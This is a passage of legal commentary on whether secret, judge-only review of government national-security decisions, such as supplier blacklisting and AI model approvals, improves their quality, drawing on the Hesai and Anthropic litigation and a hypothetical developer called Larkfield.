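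The usual reply, which extends the argument of *Secret Reason-Giving*, is that officials prepare better records when they know a judge will read them. Deeks adds in a Lawfare article that giving reasons in secret can improve both the quality and the legitimacy of national security decisions. Critics would answer that making the decisions seem more legitimate is a problem if their quality does not improve.

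The recent cases only partly support the reply. Hesai's lawsuit did lead to a fuller record, as Garcia recounts. But the Pentagon relisted the company at once, so it may have just found better support for a choice it had already made.

In the Anthropic case, Michael swore on March 17 that the company might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. A week later, he dropped that claim in his next statement and discussed only the risk from updates. But Anthropic could read the accusation and knew that it had no such access. If only a judge had read it, Michael might never have corrected it.

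*Secrecy Surrogates*, a law review article, argues that technology companies can check secret government work because they have the expertise and often the incentive. Larkfield has both, but it also needs the body's permission for its next model, so it may hesitate to accuse the body of incompetence.

The objection is therefore strongest against an ex parte statute that leaves the judge alone with the file, and much weaker against a disclosure statute. Even ex parte review is better than none, because it can expose an unlawful reason or missing evidence, and because officials cannot be sure which pages the judge will read. But she should not let the body overstate what she found. If she upheld the refusal, she could state in the public part of her opinion that she had compared the body's conclusions with its test reports, that no one from Larkfield had seen those reports, and that she had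 not decided whether the tests were any good.
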